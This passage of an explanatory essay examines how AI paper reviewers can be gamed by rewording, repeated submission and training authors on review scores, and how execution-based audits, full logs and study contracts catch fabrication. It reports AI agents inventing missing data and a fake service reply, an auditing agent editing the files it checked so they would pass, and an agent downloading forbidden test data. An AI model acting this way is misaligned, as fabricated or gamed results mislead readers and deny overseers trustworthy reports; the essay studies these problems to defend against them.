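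Not all of the 0.45 points came from honest editing. One of the four prompts told the rewriting model to manipulate the reviewer, and some rewrites added interpretations that the experiments didn't support. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) criticises the method for failing to separate scientific content from presentation. A survey, *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), describes an experiment that held the evidence fixed and revised only the presentation over several rounds of AI feedback. The revisions succeeded 75.1% of the time and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on adding new claims.

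To find out which changes matter, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, made 4,080 rewrites of 120 ICLR 2026 papers. Most changed one aspect of the writing in one of two directions, under orders to preserve the science. Five AI reviewers then scored them. The table shows the average change from the original score:

| Aspect of the writing | Bolder or more elaborate | More cautious or plainer |
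|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complexity of the language | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Fancy vocabulary barely raised the reviewer's score. Cautious claims about the paper's novelty lowered it by nearly twice as much as bold claims raised it. This is a bad incentive in AI safety research, because a developer who relies on a finding needs to know its limits.

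These averages are small, but the effects varied widely between models. Some reviewers lowered their scores for rewrites that others rewarded. Rewriting all six aspects at once raised scores substantially when Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting and hardly at all when GPT-5.5 did. Telling the reviewers to be strict lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but didn't consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to wording.

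### The trouble with honest editing

One defence of rewriting is that it makes papers better. Conferences ask reviewers to score clarity, and many researchers who write in a second language use AI to fix their English. Conference rules generally allow this, so, as Baumann and colleagues point out, laundering a paper doesn't break them.

They answer the defence by saying that nobody checks a laundered paper, that it contains no new experiments, and that authors are responsible for anything the model invents. That is a good answer to a careless author, but not to one who reads every changed sentence and finds nothing false.

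The scores that Li, Zhang and colleagues collected are better evidence against the defence. The scores for soundness and contribution rose more than the score for presentation, although the experiments were the same. If the new abstracts were simply clearer, presentation should have risen most. The new abstracts also weren't more fluent, and those from the most effective method were slightly less so. The researchers measured fluency by how predictable the text was to an older language model, which isn't quite the same as how clear it would be to a person. A clearer abstract might also help a reviewer understand why an experiment is sound, but it is hard to see why that would raise the soundness score more than the presentation score.

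An editor cannot tell from one abstract whether its author cheated, because an author who revises for readers and one who keeps whatever scores best may end up with the same sentence. The two differ in their discarded drafts, which the venue never receives.

Testing the reviewer probably makes more sense than policing the author. A venue could have its AI reviewer score several faithful paraphrases of the same paper. If the scores vary more than they do when the model repeatedly reviews identical text, the model is reacting to the wording. *Style over Substance?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison, using ten reviews of each of ten papers to measure how much each model's scores vary when the text is unchanged.

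### How repeatable the scores are

Language models choose words partly at random, so the same model can give the same paper different scores. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that Zongrui Yang's team at the University of Auckland measured this with nearly 14,000 reviews of 200 ICLR papers. Each model reviewed each paper ten times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Sol, the most consistent model, gave the same score all ten times for only 56.5% of papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for just over 30%.

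Getting ten identical scores in a row is a demanding test, although Voss treats falling short of it as a basic failure. If every review had the same independent chance q of giving a paper's usual score, all ten would give it with probability q^10. Setting q^10 to 0.565 gives q ≈ 0.94, so a single review would give the usual score about 94% of the time. Papers differ, though, and the unstable scores are probably concentrated in some of them. Scores also stayed within one point across all ten reviews for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model.

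Human reviewers agree with one another much less. Across 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two. This compares different people, though, and one person can't review a paper ten times with no memory of the earlier attempts.

A repeatable score isn't necessarily informative, because a reviewer that gives nearly every paper the same score will be very consistent. The 20 models that Guo tested gave one of the two middle ratings on a four-point scale in 473 of 475 reviews. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2 to 23 of 24 papers.

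*PaperScorer* (2026) found that GPT-5.4's scores were almost deterministic and Gemini 3.1 Pro's were noticeably random. But switching models changes the result far more than rerunning the same one. When Guo reran four models, between one and five of about 24 papers crossed the line between acceptance and rejection. Replacing a model with a newer version had a much larger effect. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 82% of the papers above the acceptance line, compared with 12% for Opus 5.5, released in September. The share fell similarly for Gemini, from 79% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 8% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

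Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, compared different models' reviews of 200 articles that leading journals had already published. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. An author who can try several models and choose a lenient one therefore has more to gain than one who keeps asking the same model.

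### Trying again until it works

Repeated attempts make a bad paper more likely to pass review, just as they make an author more likely to find a favoured reviewer. If an unsound paper has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts.

Repeated attempts can do a lot of damage to a venue by raising the share of unsound papers it accepts. Suppose there are 100 unsound papers, each with a 5% chance of acceptance per attempt, and 100 sound papers, each with a 50% chance. If each paper is submitted once, the venue accepts about 50 sound papers and 5 unsound ones, so 9% of its accepted papers are unsound. If each can be submitted up to 20 times, the venue accepts practically all the sound papers and about 64 unsound ones, which raises the unsound share to 39% even though the reviewer is just as accurate as before.

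The 64% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. If the reviewer always misses the flaw in 5% of unsound papers and always notices it in the rest, trying again does not improve the odds. Real reviewers are probably somewhere in between, so 64% is closer to a worst case than a forecast. An author can make the attempts more independent by rewording the paper or changing venues.

Authors can also collect several scores and show only the best one. If chance makes the scores vary in a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), the highest of several will on average be this far above the mean:

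| Number of scores | Expected lead of the highest, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Li, Zhang and colleagues describe a paper whose eight ratings range from 3 to 5, with a standard deviation of about 0.64. The best of ten such ratings would be about one point above the average, which is as much as their successful rewrites gained. The gain is smaller when the reviewer is more consistent. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found an average standard deviation of 0.227 for GPT-4o mini, so the best of ten would gain only about 0.35 points. These figures are approximate because real ratings are usually whole numbers.

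Making the reviewer's scores more repeatable stops authors from gaining by resubmitting the same paper until it happens to score well. But it also makes it slightly easier to tune a paper's wording to the reviewer, because an author can see the real effect of each change on the score straight away.

Human authors have always tried one journal after another. ICLR (2026) accepted 27.4% of its submissions. A paper with that chance at every conference would have a 62% chance of being accepted within three tries and an 80% chance within five. The NeurIPS experiment with two committees showed that luck also matters a lot in acceptance.

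But resubmitting a paper to human reviewers is slow. Journals and conferences normally forbid submitting a paper to more than one venue at a time, and each round takes months. At three submissions a year, 20 attempts would take nearly seven years, and most people would give up or write something better. AI review is much faster, and at the AAAI-26 system's price, 20 attempts would cost less than $20.

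Some authors already submit several slightly different versions of one paper at once. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* relays a notice from ICLR about authors who did this without disclosing it, in some cases using a language model to paraphrase the paper.

### Training an author on the reviewer's scores

Picking the highest-scoring of ten papers gives an AI author one lucky paper, but training the author on the reviewer's scores changes how it writes and so raises the scores of all its later papers.

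*CycleResearcher* (2024) built such a system with the aim of automating research, not cheating. It has two language models. CycleResearcher plans studies and writes papers, and CycleReviewer imitates peer review. The training works roughly like this:

1. The author model writes several papers.
2. The reviewer model scores them.
3. Training makes the author model more likely to produce text like the higher-scoring papers and less likely to produce text like the lower-scoring ones.
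4. The improved author writes new papers, and the cycle repeats.

The third step uses SimPO, which adjusts the author model to make the better texts more probable relative to the worse ones. It averages the log-probability over the words in each text, so length alone doesn't give a text an advantage or disadvantage.

Simulated reviewers rated the resulting papers nearly as high as human preprints. But the author model had been trained to score well with a simulated reviewer, so a high score could mean that it learned to do better research or that it learned what raises the score. More scores from the same kind of reviewer can't distinguish between the two.

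Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to earn its reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. An operator who trains an agent on review scores could easily cause this without intending to. A reviewer's score depends partly on the research and partly on the reviewer's taste, and training optimizes for both. If rewriting an abstract costs a dollar and raises the score as much as a better experiment, the agent will probably learn to rewrite abstracts before it learns to run better experiments. The operator could end up with an agent that is mainly good at writing for the reviewer.

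### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use an evolutionary game to model what might happen when a whole research community adapts like this. In the game, people gradually switch to whichever strategy is working better.

Authors choose between acceptance-oriented research, designed to get good reviews, and exploratory research, which takes more effort and is less certain to be well received. Reviewers choose between careful review and superficial review, which relies on signs of quality that are easy to check. Authors and reviewers could each be people or AI systems. The share of acceptance-oriented authors is x, and the share of superficial reviews is y.

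In the main example, an accepted paper is worth 1 to its author. Acceptance-oriented papers cost 0.1 to produce and exploratory ones cost 0.2. Careful reviewers accept 45% of acceptance-oriented papers and 65% of exploratory ones, and superficial reviewers do the reverse. Subtracting the cost from the chance of acceptance gives the author's average payoff:

| | Careful review | Superficial review |
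|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented paper | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Exploratory paper | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The advantage of acceptance-oriented work is therefore −0.1 + 0.4y, where y is the share of reviews that are superficial. It ranges from −0.1 when all reviews are careful to +0.3 when all are superficial. It becomes positive once more than a quarter of reviews are superficial, so authors can start to switch to acceptance-oriented work while most reviews are still careful.

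Reviewers respond to their workload. Acceptance-oriented papers are cheap to produce, so there are more of them to check, and cutting corners saves more time. In the example, the advantage of superficial review is −0.2 + 0.4x, which becomes positive once more than half of authors are acceptance-oriented. Two equations describe how the shares change over time:

- rate of change of x = x(1 − x)(−0.1 + 0.4y)
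- rate of change of y = ρy(1 − y)(−0.2 + 0.4x)

Here ρ is how fast reviewers adapt relative to authors. The factors x(1 − x) and y(1 − y) make change slow when nearly everyone is doing the same thing, since few people are left to imitate or convert.

The community almost always ends up in one of two stable states. Either all authors explore and all reviewers are careful, or all authors chase acceptance and all reviews are superficial. The outcome depends on where the community starts and how fast authors and reviewers adapt. In the second, worse state, a lone author who switches to exploring gets rejected more often, and a lone reviewer who switches to careful reviewing does more work for less reward.

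Both states accept 65% of papers, so their publication figures look the same. If an accepted exploratory paper has a scientific value of 1 and an accepted acceptance-oriented paper has a value of 0.6, the average value per submission is 0.65 in the good state and 0.39 in the bad one. This 40% loss follows from the assumed value of 0.6. If acceptance-oriented papers had a value of 1.2 instead, the state called bad would be the better one, although everyone would behave the same way.

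Liu and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from any conference. The model shows how a community could get stuck but doesn't estimate how likely that is. One result is especially relevant to research agents. If acceptance-oriented authors can write twice as many papers, their payoff under careful review doubles to 0.70, which is higher than the 0.45 for exploration. The good state then stops being stable, even though reviewing was careful to begin with.

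The assumption about workload fits AI reviewers less well. A person with too many papers to review gets tired, but a venue can run more copies of a model. If the venue can afford careful AI review however many papers arrive, the link from x to reviewer behaviour disappears and the loop breaks. The link could return if careful review means rerunning experiments, because that uses computing power for every paper and a venue short of money might skip it.

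The model also gives a rough idea of how much intervention an entrenched problem would need. The venue could pay for careful assessments that override the superficial ones. In the example, if all other reviews were superficial, these assessments would have to cover more than 75% of submissions before acceptance-oriented work stopped being worthwhile. Alternatively, the venue could reward careful reviewers by more than 0.2, a fifth of the value of an accepted paper. A temporary reward can be enough if it lasts until the new habits sustain each other, but the community returns to its old habits if the reward ends too soon.

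### Limiting attempts and averaging reviews

Limiting the number of attempts reduces the advantage of persistence. With three attempts instead of 20, the unsound paper in the earlier example gets through 14% of the time instead of 64%, while the sound paper still gets through 88% of the time. The other 12% of sound papers are rejected, and that share rises quickly at a selective venue. If each attempt had a 27.4% chance of success, 38% of papers would fail all three.

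A waiting period might be fairer. An honest author often needs several months to respond to criticism, whereas a research agent would lose most of its advantage in speed. With six months between attempts, 20 attempts would take almost ten years. But an author with only a small mistake to fix would also have to wait. Both rules work only if the venue can recognise a reworded paper as a resubmission, and neither stops an agent from practising on a private copy of the reviewer.

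Averaging several reviews reduces the role of luck without restricting anyone. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a paper with a 5% chance of passing a single review has a usual score about 1.64 standard deviations below the passing score. The average of four independent reviews has half the standard deviation, so the same gap equals 3.29 of these smaller standard deviations. The chance of passing drops to 0.05%, and the chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts is only about 1%.

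Most honest authors would benefit as well. A sound paper that usually scores half a standard deviation above the line would pass 84% of the time instead of 69%. Good papers that the model consistently undervalues would do worse. If such a paper usually scores half a standard deviation below the line, its chance of acceptance would fall from 31% to 16%. Unusual work may be the most likely to suffer, since it would be accepted by luck less often than under the old system.

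Averaging a model's reviews does not remove its biases. Li, Zhang and colleagues used the average of eight reviews to decide whether a new abstract had raised a paper's score, so a venue that averaged eight reviews would also have given those papers the higher scores. In their tests, the ratings of a reworded paper often agreed more closely than those of the original, which would make the inflated score look more trustworthy. Averaging can also bring only a modest gain in accuracy. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, averaging five ratings by GPT-4o mini instead of using one raised the correlation used to measure accuracy from 0.396 to 0.482. Most of the improvement came from the second rating. The model was given only abstracts, so a newer one reading whole papers might do better.

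### A fresh reviewer for the final decision

A venue could also leave the final decision to a reviewer that the author has never encountered. This works very well against luck, because a score that was the best of ten by pure chance will, on average, fall all the way back to normal in a new review.

It works less well when the author has found wording that the model really prefers. Suppose an author writes ten versions of a paper, and the model's real preference for them varies with standard deviation a, while chance adds noise with standard deviation b. The version with the highest score will look 1.54 × √(a² + b²) points better than average. In a fresh review by the same model, the expected gain is

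1.54 × a² / √(a² + b²)

If a and b are both 0.5, the best version looks 1.09 points better and keeps 0.54 of those points. A different model would remove more of the apparent gain, but only to the extent that its scoring tendencies differ.

AI reviewers don't seem to differ enough to stop an abstract tuned to one from raising its score with another. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested their rewritten abstracts on reviewers from another company and on reviewers with different prompts. The rewrites succeeded less often, but the successful ones raised scores by about as much as before, even though the team hadn't tried to make them work on several models at once. The results also suggest that keeping the review prompt secret, as the AAAI-26 organisers did, gives only partial protection.

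The fresh reviewer should judge the paper before seeing any earlier AI reviews. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026) reports on a December 2026 study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, in which nine AI systems made final decisions on conference papers. All nine disagreed with the conference's real decision on 11.2% of the papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. The conference may have been wrong about some of these papers, but an inflated review could still lead a final reviewer to overrate a paper.

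Requiring approval from a second reviewer also gives honest authors an extra chance of rejection. If a sound paper has a 50% chance with each of two independent reviewers, it passes both 25% of the time. The unsound paper's chance falls from 5% to 0.25%, so 20 attempts get it through about 5% of the time. A venue could compensate by making the first stage more lenient. It would also have to calibrate the new model, since an author reviewed by Opus 5.5 instead of Opus 4.6 would face a very different standard. Telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted didn't help in Guo's tests, where the gap between those two versions was still 79 percentage points. Their rankings of the papers agreed much better, with a correlation of 0.73 in a separate sample, so accepting a fixed share of the top-ranked papers would be safer than using a fixed score.

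### Giving authors less feedback

Shorter reviews would give a dishonest author less information to exploit, but they would probably hurt everyone else more than any other remedy would. Detailed criticism is the main thing AI reviewers do well, judging by the results of King and Worthington and of Biswas and colleagues.

Withholding the criticism might do little to stop cheating. In Li, Wang and colleagues' experiment, a rewriting model that had read a review of its first attempt didn't consistently do better than one that rewrote the paper a second time without a review. The search for better abstracts used only scores, not the reviewer's comments.

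It makes more sense to give authors the comments and withhold the score, as AAAI-26 did. Without the score, a dishonest author has to guess which version the venue's reviewer prefers, or practise on another model and hope that the result carries over. Honest authors lose little, because a list of errors is more useful than a number for revising a paper.

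## Findings that cannot be checked from the paper alone

Rewording a paper doesn't change its experiments, but a dishonest author can also invent experiments, or run dozens and report only the one that worked. Someone who reads only the paper has to trust the reported results. Human reviewers have always had this problem, and one medical journal has measured how much they can miss.

### Invented data in human research

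Paper mills rely on reviewers seeing only the manuscript, which just has to look as though it came from a laboratory. Making up convincing data by hand is slow, so many fraudsters copy images, text or numbers from earlier papers, and fraud investigators look for the copies.

Two tools can catch errors in a paper's statistics. The GRIM test checks whether a reported average is possible for the number of people in a study. If 28 people each give a whole-number rating, for example, the average can't be 3.45, because the ratings would have to add up to 96.6. The nearest possible totals, 96 and 97, give averages of 3.43 and 3.46. The other tool, statcheck, recalculates p-values from the other statistics in a paper. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers ran it on roughly 250,000 p-values and found that about half of the papers contained at least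 one that didn't match. Most of these were presumably honest mistakes.

*TAB-AUDIT* (2026) points out that nobody designed these tools for papers entirely fabricated by a language model. A model can write a short program that generates a fake dataset and calculates every statistic from it, so all the averages will be possible and all the p-values will match their test statistics.

The best measurement of what a paper can hide comes from Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*. Carlisle, an editor at Anaesthesia, examined 526 trials that the journal received between February 2017 and March 2020. In each, chance decided which patients got which treatment. For 153 of them, Carlisle also had the individual patient records, a spreadsheet with one row per patient:

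| | Trials | False data | Fatally flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patient records | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without patient records | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| All | 526 | 73 (14%) | 43 (8%) |

At first Carlisle asked for records only when a trial already seemed suspicious, which could have widened the gap between 44% and 2%. In early 2019 the journal began requesting them routinely from authors in seven countries that submitted many papers. Carlisle then found false data in 59 of the 137 trials with records, or 43%, so suspicion of particular papers can't explain most of the result. Comparing all the submissions from before and after the change is probably fairer. Carlisle found false data in 4% of the earlier ones and 29% of the later ones.

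The records helped because they contained many more numbers. A typical paper gave about ten figures describing the patients at the start of a trial, while the median spreadsheet had more than 4,500 cells. Carlisle coloured cells by value, sorted the rows in different ways and looked for repetition. One trial's spreadsheet arrived after Carlisle had edited the paper through five revisions and the journal had published it. Sorting the rows by age, height and weight revealed several copied blocks of data. In another case, the authors said that an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

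Carlisle had earlier developed a test that needs only the summary figures in a paper. If a trial assigned patients at random, the differences between groups at the start should look random. According to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, this test prompted an investigation that led to 172 retractions for a single researcher. But it works best on many papers by the same author. Of the 73 *Anaesthesia* trials with false data, 61 looked normal on this test.

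Carlisle counted wrong calculations and impossible values as false data whether or not the authors knew about them, so the 44% is not a rate of fraud. Carlisle also acknowledges that the classifications are one person's opinion, and missed some false data on a first look at the spreadsheets, so the figures could be too low as well as too high.

Unreliable trials can affect medical treatment. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* describes a check of 374 trials from 18 Cochrane reviews, which summarise the evidence on medical questions. The checkers concluded that 95 of the trials were too untrustworthy to include, and removing them made an important difference to the conclusions of six reviews.

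### Papers with no experiments behind them

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, tested whether AI reviewers would notice that an AI author had made everything up. They had GPT-5 write machine learning papers without running any experiments. It invented and graphed the results, using deceptions such as exaggerated improvements and one-sided comparisons. Three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed the papers, and the researchers averaged their scores.

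The same reviewers also scored 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions to set a realistic pass mark. A pass mark of 7 gave an acceptance rate closest to the conference's 32%. Between 32% and 67% of the invented papers reached that mark, depending on the kind of deception. They did at least as well as real submissions, and the most successful group did about twice as well. With a pass mark of 6.67, the range was 49% to 82%.

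Some AI reviewers raised integrity concerns about a paper and still scored it high enough for acceptance. o3 raised such concerns about 26% to 51% of the papers, depending on the deception, and gave acceptance-level scores to between 26% and 52% of the papers it flagged. The other two models flagged fewer than one paper in ten, so their rates of acceptance-level scores for flagged papers, which reach 100% for o4-mini, are based on only a handful of papers.

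A venue could deal with the contradiction by refusing to accept any flagged paper until a senior reviewer has investigated it, as Jiang and colleagues recommend. This would help only if the flags were reliable. In a test on 50 real papers and 50 invented ones, the three models told them apart with 45% to 67% accuracy, while guessing would get 50%. The best result came from o3, which caught 82% of the invented papers but also flagged 45% of the real ones. If 50 of a conference's 1,000 submissions were invented, o3 would catch about 41 of them and wrongly flag about 427 real papers, so about nine out of ten flags would be false alarms.

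Asking the models to look for fabrication as part of the review led the panel to raise more concerns, but it also increased the acceptance rate at the stricter mark from 28% to 44%.

All three reviewer models date from early 2025, and current models would probably do better. But the experiment also made the reviewers' task easier in some ways, because the author model got no feedback, couldn't revise a rejected paper and embedded no instructions in its papers.

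More recent studies have mostly tested a different kind of flaw. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 new papers on astrophysics and machine learning. When asked only for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 81.1% of the errors in the machine learning papers.

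A reviewer could find these planted errors by checking the paper's text, its calculations or the sources it cited. A competent fabricator would leave no such errors. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) warns that people could game automated auditors by fabricating consistent results.

A better model can't completely solve this problem. If a real experiment and a fake one could both have led to exactly the same paper, a reviewer can't tell from the paper which one happened. The reviewer can at most judge that a result is too good to be true, and will sometimes wrongly doubt a real discovery. AI reviewers may also be poor at this judgement. More than 85% of published results are positive, and *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) suggests that a model trained on them may not be able to recognize failure, though nobody has tested this yet.

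Some models don't seem to look closely at the evidence they are given. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review* (2026), AI reviewers described figures that the researchers had not given them. When the reviewers did get the figures, they gave slightly higher scores and found fewer errors.

### Agents that fill in missing results

Jiang and colleagues told GPT-5 to fabricate, whereas Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, studied whether research agents would fabricate without being told to. They built 33 tasks that an agent could not honestly finish, for example because a data file was empty. The correct response was to stop and explain why. They ran seven models on all 33 tasks, for a total of 231 runs.

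People who examined the reports and logs found problems in 34.2% of the runs. In 36 runs (15.6%) the agent committed misconduct, and in the other problem runs its work was flawed but not dishonest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed misconduct once, GPT-5.2 twice and Kimi 2.5 Pro 12 times. Because Yang and colleagues designed every situation to tempt the agent, these rates don't measure how often agents fabricate results in ordinary research.

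The missing-data cases are the most worrying. All seven models generated artificial data instead of stopping, and differed only in whether they disclosed it. In one run, Claude received a file with nine column headings and no data. It reported loading 2,400 rows of sensor readings, gave average temperatures and vibration levels for machines it had invented, and drew up a maintenance schedule for them.

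When Yang and colleagues removed the wording that pressed the agents to finish the task, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. The agents made up data just as often but usually said so. An operator who wants honest reports should therefore tell the agent that an unfinished task is acceptable.

Agents may misattribute real numbers in their papers more often than they invent them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reanalysed a benchmark in which nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems. Only 21 of the 135 resulting submissions had passed an AI judge's integrity check. The researchers took 256 numerical claims from 18 of the submissions and tried to trace each one to its source by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed somewhere in the agent's files, but they came from a different experiment, measure or run than the paper claimed.

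A misattributed number may be an honest mix-up, or the agent may have chosen it because it looked better. Readers are equally misled in both cases. The obvious automatic check is to search the files for the reported number, but in this sample that check would have accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers.

### From the claim to the code to the rerun

To catch problems like these, a reviewer needs more than the paper. Execution-based review, which inspects or reruns the code and data behind a claim, goes roughly like this:

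1. **Collect the materials.** The author submits the code, the data, the original plan and the logs of every run along with the paper.
2. **Trace each claim to its source.** For every important number, the reviewer finds the run that produced it and checks that this was the experiment the paper describes.
3. **Compare the code with the description.** The code may use a different method from the one in the paper, or leave out some of the data.
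4. **Rerun the experiment.** Someone who hasn't seen the reported results runs the code from scratch, and a separate reviewer compares the two sets of results.
5. **Try the finding somewhere new.** The reviewer tests whether it also holds for other data or another model.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that can do part of the second step. It checks the words around a number as well as the number itself. Human checkers agreed with its certifications 92% of the time (78 of 85 claims). But it certified only 23% of the claims, and most of the rest were also fine, so a venue shouldn't treat an uncertified number as evidence of cheating.

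A rerun doesn't have to match the reported result exactly, because many experiments involve chance. If a result varies between runs with a standard deviation of s, two honestly reported runs will differ by less than about 2.8s (2 × √2 × s) 95% of the time. The reviewer often has to repeat the experiment several times to estimate s.

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of review for research on the inner workings of AI models. Their system, MechEvalAgent, runs on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. They tested it on 30 projects, 20 done by research agents and 10 by people. Human experts reviewed the same projects with the same checklist.

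In one project, a research agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72 when it repeated the experiment. The code showed that the results differed because the research agent had used only the first 20 examples, which its report didn't mention. This didn't make the reported result look better than the true one, but a reader couldn't have discovered it from the report alone.

MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the checks. It found 67 of the 87 problems the experts found, plus 51 they missed. It usually took less than half an hour on an agent's project, while the experts took an average of 2.2 hours. The 20 problems that only the experts caught mostly involved interpretation. For example, an agent reported a figure from a single translation task as if it were the average for all the tasks.

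When Bai and colleagues gave the system only the report, or let it read the code but not run it, its agreement with the experts fell to about 45%, and it failed too much of the work. Jiang and colleagues' reviewers passed too much, so a reviewer without evidence may be either too harsh or too generous.

The 80% figure may be somewhat too high, because the human experts were three of the paper's own authors and only one of them reviewed each project. In early runs, MechEvalAgent also sometimes edited the files it was examining so that they would pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and tracked any changes, and a venue should do the same.

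### What full records add

Logs are especially useful for detecting selective reporting. If an agent runs 20 experiments on a method that does nothing, it will probably get at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold. A paper that describes only that experiment can be accurate in every detail, and a rerun with the same settings may reproduce the result. A reviewer with a log of all 20 would see that the paper omitted the others.

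*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found that AI auditors looking for this and similar problems did little better than chance with the paper alone, but much better with the logs and code. Liu and colleagues report that Luo and colleagues (2026) measured an accuracy of 53.7% with the paper alone and 81.5% with the records.

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues' *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a research agent that saves a record of every step. The team took 50 claims from one of the agent's projects, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked an AI auditor to find the altered ones. They measured its success with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged claims that were false with the share of false claims that it flagged. A perfect auditor scores 1.

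The auditor scored 0.965 with the full records and 0.268 with only the report. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the one with only the report must have missed most of the false claims.

How well an auditor can check an agent's work also depends on how the agent organises its records. The same auditor did worse on the records of two other research agents, partly because the evidence was scattered across many files. In one case, all three auditors missed that the report had dropped a warning about using the same data to choose a model and to test it.

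Queen and colleagues also asked eight people to find planted errors in a paper within an hour. The four who had the paper and code found an average of 0.25, while the four who also had the records and an AI auditor to question found an average of 3.5. The groups were tiny, but the large difference suggests that publishing code alone doesn't help a busy reviewer much.

One of the auditors also found that the research agent had downloaded test data the team had told it to avoid, which would have made its predictions look better than they were. The auditor traced the download to a particular round. The team restored the state saved before that round, blocked the download and continued from there.

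In the experiments with altered claims, however, the researchers changed only the claims, so the records still contained the truth. A dishonest agent could falsify the records too. Yang and colleagues saw agents do this by inventing missing results. In one run, Qwen 3.5 had no access to an outside service it needed, so it wrote a fake reply from the service, including a message number and usage statistics.

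Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* that research agents can game the measures people use to judge their work. They recommend testing an agent's claims with criteria and evidence that the agent doesn't control. A venue could do this by running the experiments on its own computers, or by getting usage records directly from the company that supplied the computing power. It could also use a held-out test, whose contents the author never sees.

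Most research agents don't yet meet this standard. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the logs or random seeds (the starting numbers for random number generation) needed to reproduce a run.

### Agreeing on the experiment beforehand

Even when every submitted file is accurate and complete, the files may not show what was left out. Suppose an author planned 24 runs, four of them crashed, and the submission contains only the other 20. The 20 runs contain no errors, but the crashes may have happened under the conditions where the method works badly. A reviewer can notice the gap only if they know that 24 runs were planned.

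Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, propose that research agents work under a "study contract". Before the experiment starts, a person approves a document that fixes:

- the question and how broad a conclusion the study may draw
- the data, the methods to compare and the measure of success
- the list of runs
- the evidence that the agent must produce for each claim
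- the changes that the agent may make along the way without asking

Software then compares the contract with what the agent did. In the example, it would have to account for all 24 runs, and a retry wouldn't count as an extra run. The agent can propose changes to the contract but can't approve them. Waks and Glocker stress that the record of the agent's actions must reach the software by a route the agent can't tamper with, because otherwise the agent could fake the record.

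To illustrate the problem, they planted one fault in each of eight small study packages and showed the packages to 18 AI models without the contracts. When the fault was a contradiction within the files, such as two methods that had received unequal amounts of training, 16 to 18 of the models flagged it. Almost none flagged missing material. Two models flagged a missing description of how the data was divided, and one flagged a missing results file.

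The models were not necessarily careless. Waks and Glocker had told them to abstain if they lacked the information to decide, and none of them called a faulty package clean. The same missing file could be a serious omission under one contract and irrelevant under another, so even a more skilled model could not have judged it without knowing which contract applied.

A simple program that had the contracts caught all eight faults, but Waks and Glocker had written a rule for each fault in advance, and they acknowledge that the comparison with the models wasn't fair. They haven't yet tested whether contracts improve the work of real research agents. An agent that gets credit for fulfilling its contracts might learn to propose trivial studies.

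Human scientists have a similar safeguard called a registered report. They submit their question and methods to a journal before they collect data. Reviewers suggest improvements, and the journal promises to publish the study whatever the result, as long as the scientists follow the plan. This removes much of the incentive to hide a disappointing result or change the question after seeing the data.

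The promise to publish should work equally well for AI authors, or for the people who run them. It would also discourage tuning a paper to the reviewer's score, since the main decision comes before there are results. However, a research agent can run a short experiment in minutes, see that it works and then submit the plan as if the experiment were still to come. A person can cheat in the same way, but a clinical trial takes years and leaves traces in hospitals. Anthropic also used plans frozen before results in its automated alignment research, but it ran the system itself. An outside venue would need an experiment the agent couldn't have run beforehand, such as one on a new dataset that the venue releases only after approving the plan.

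### Data, reruns and arguments

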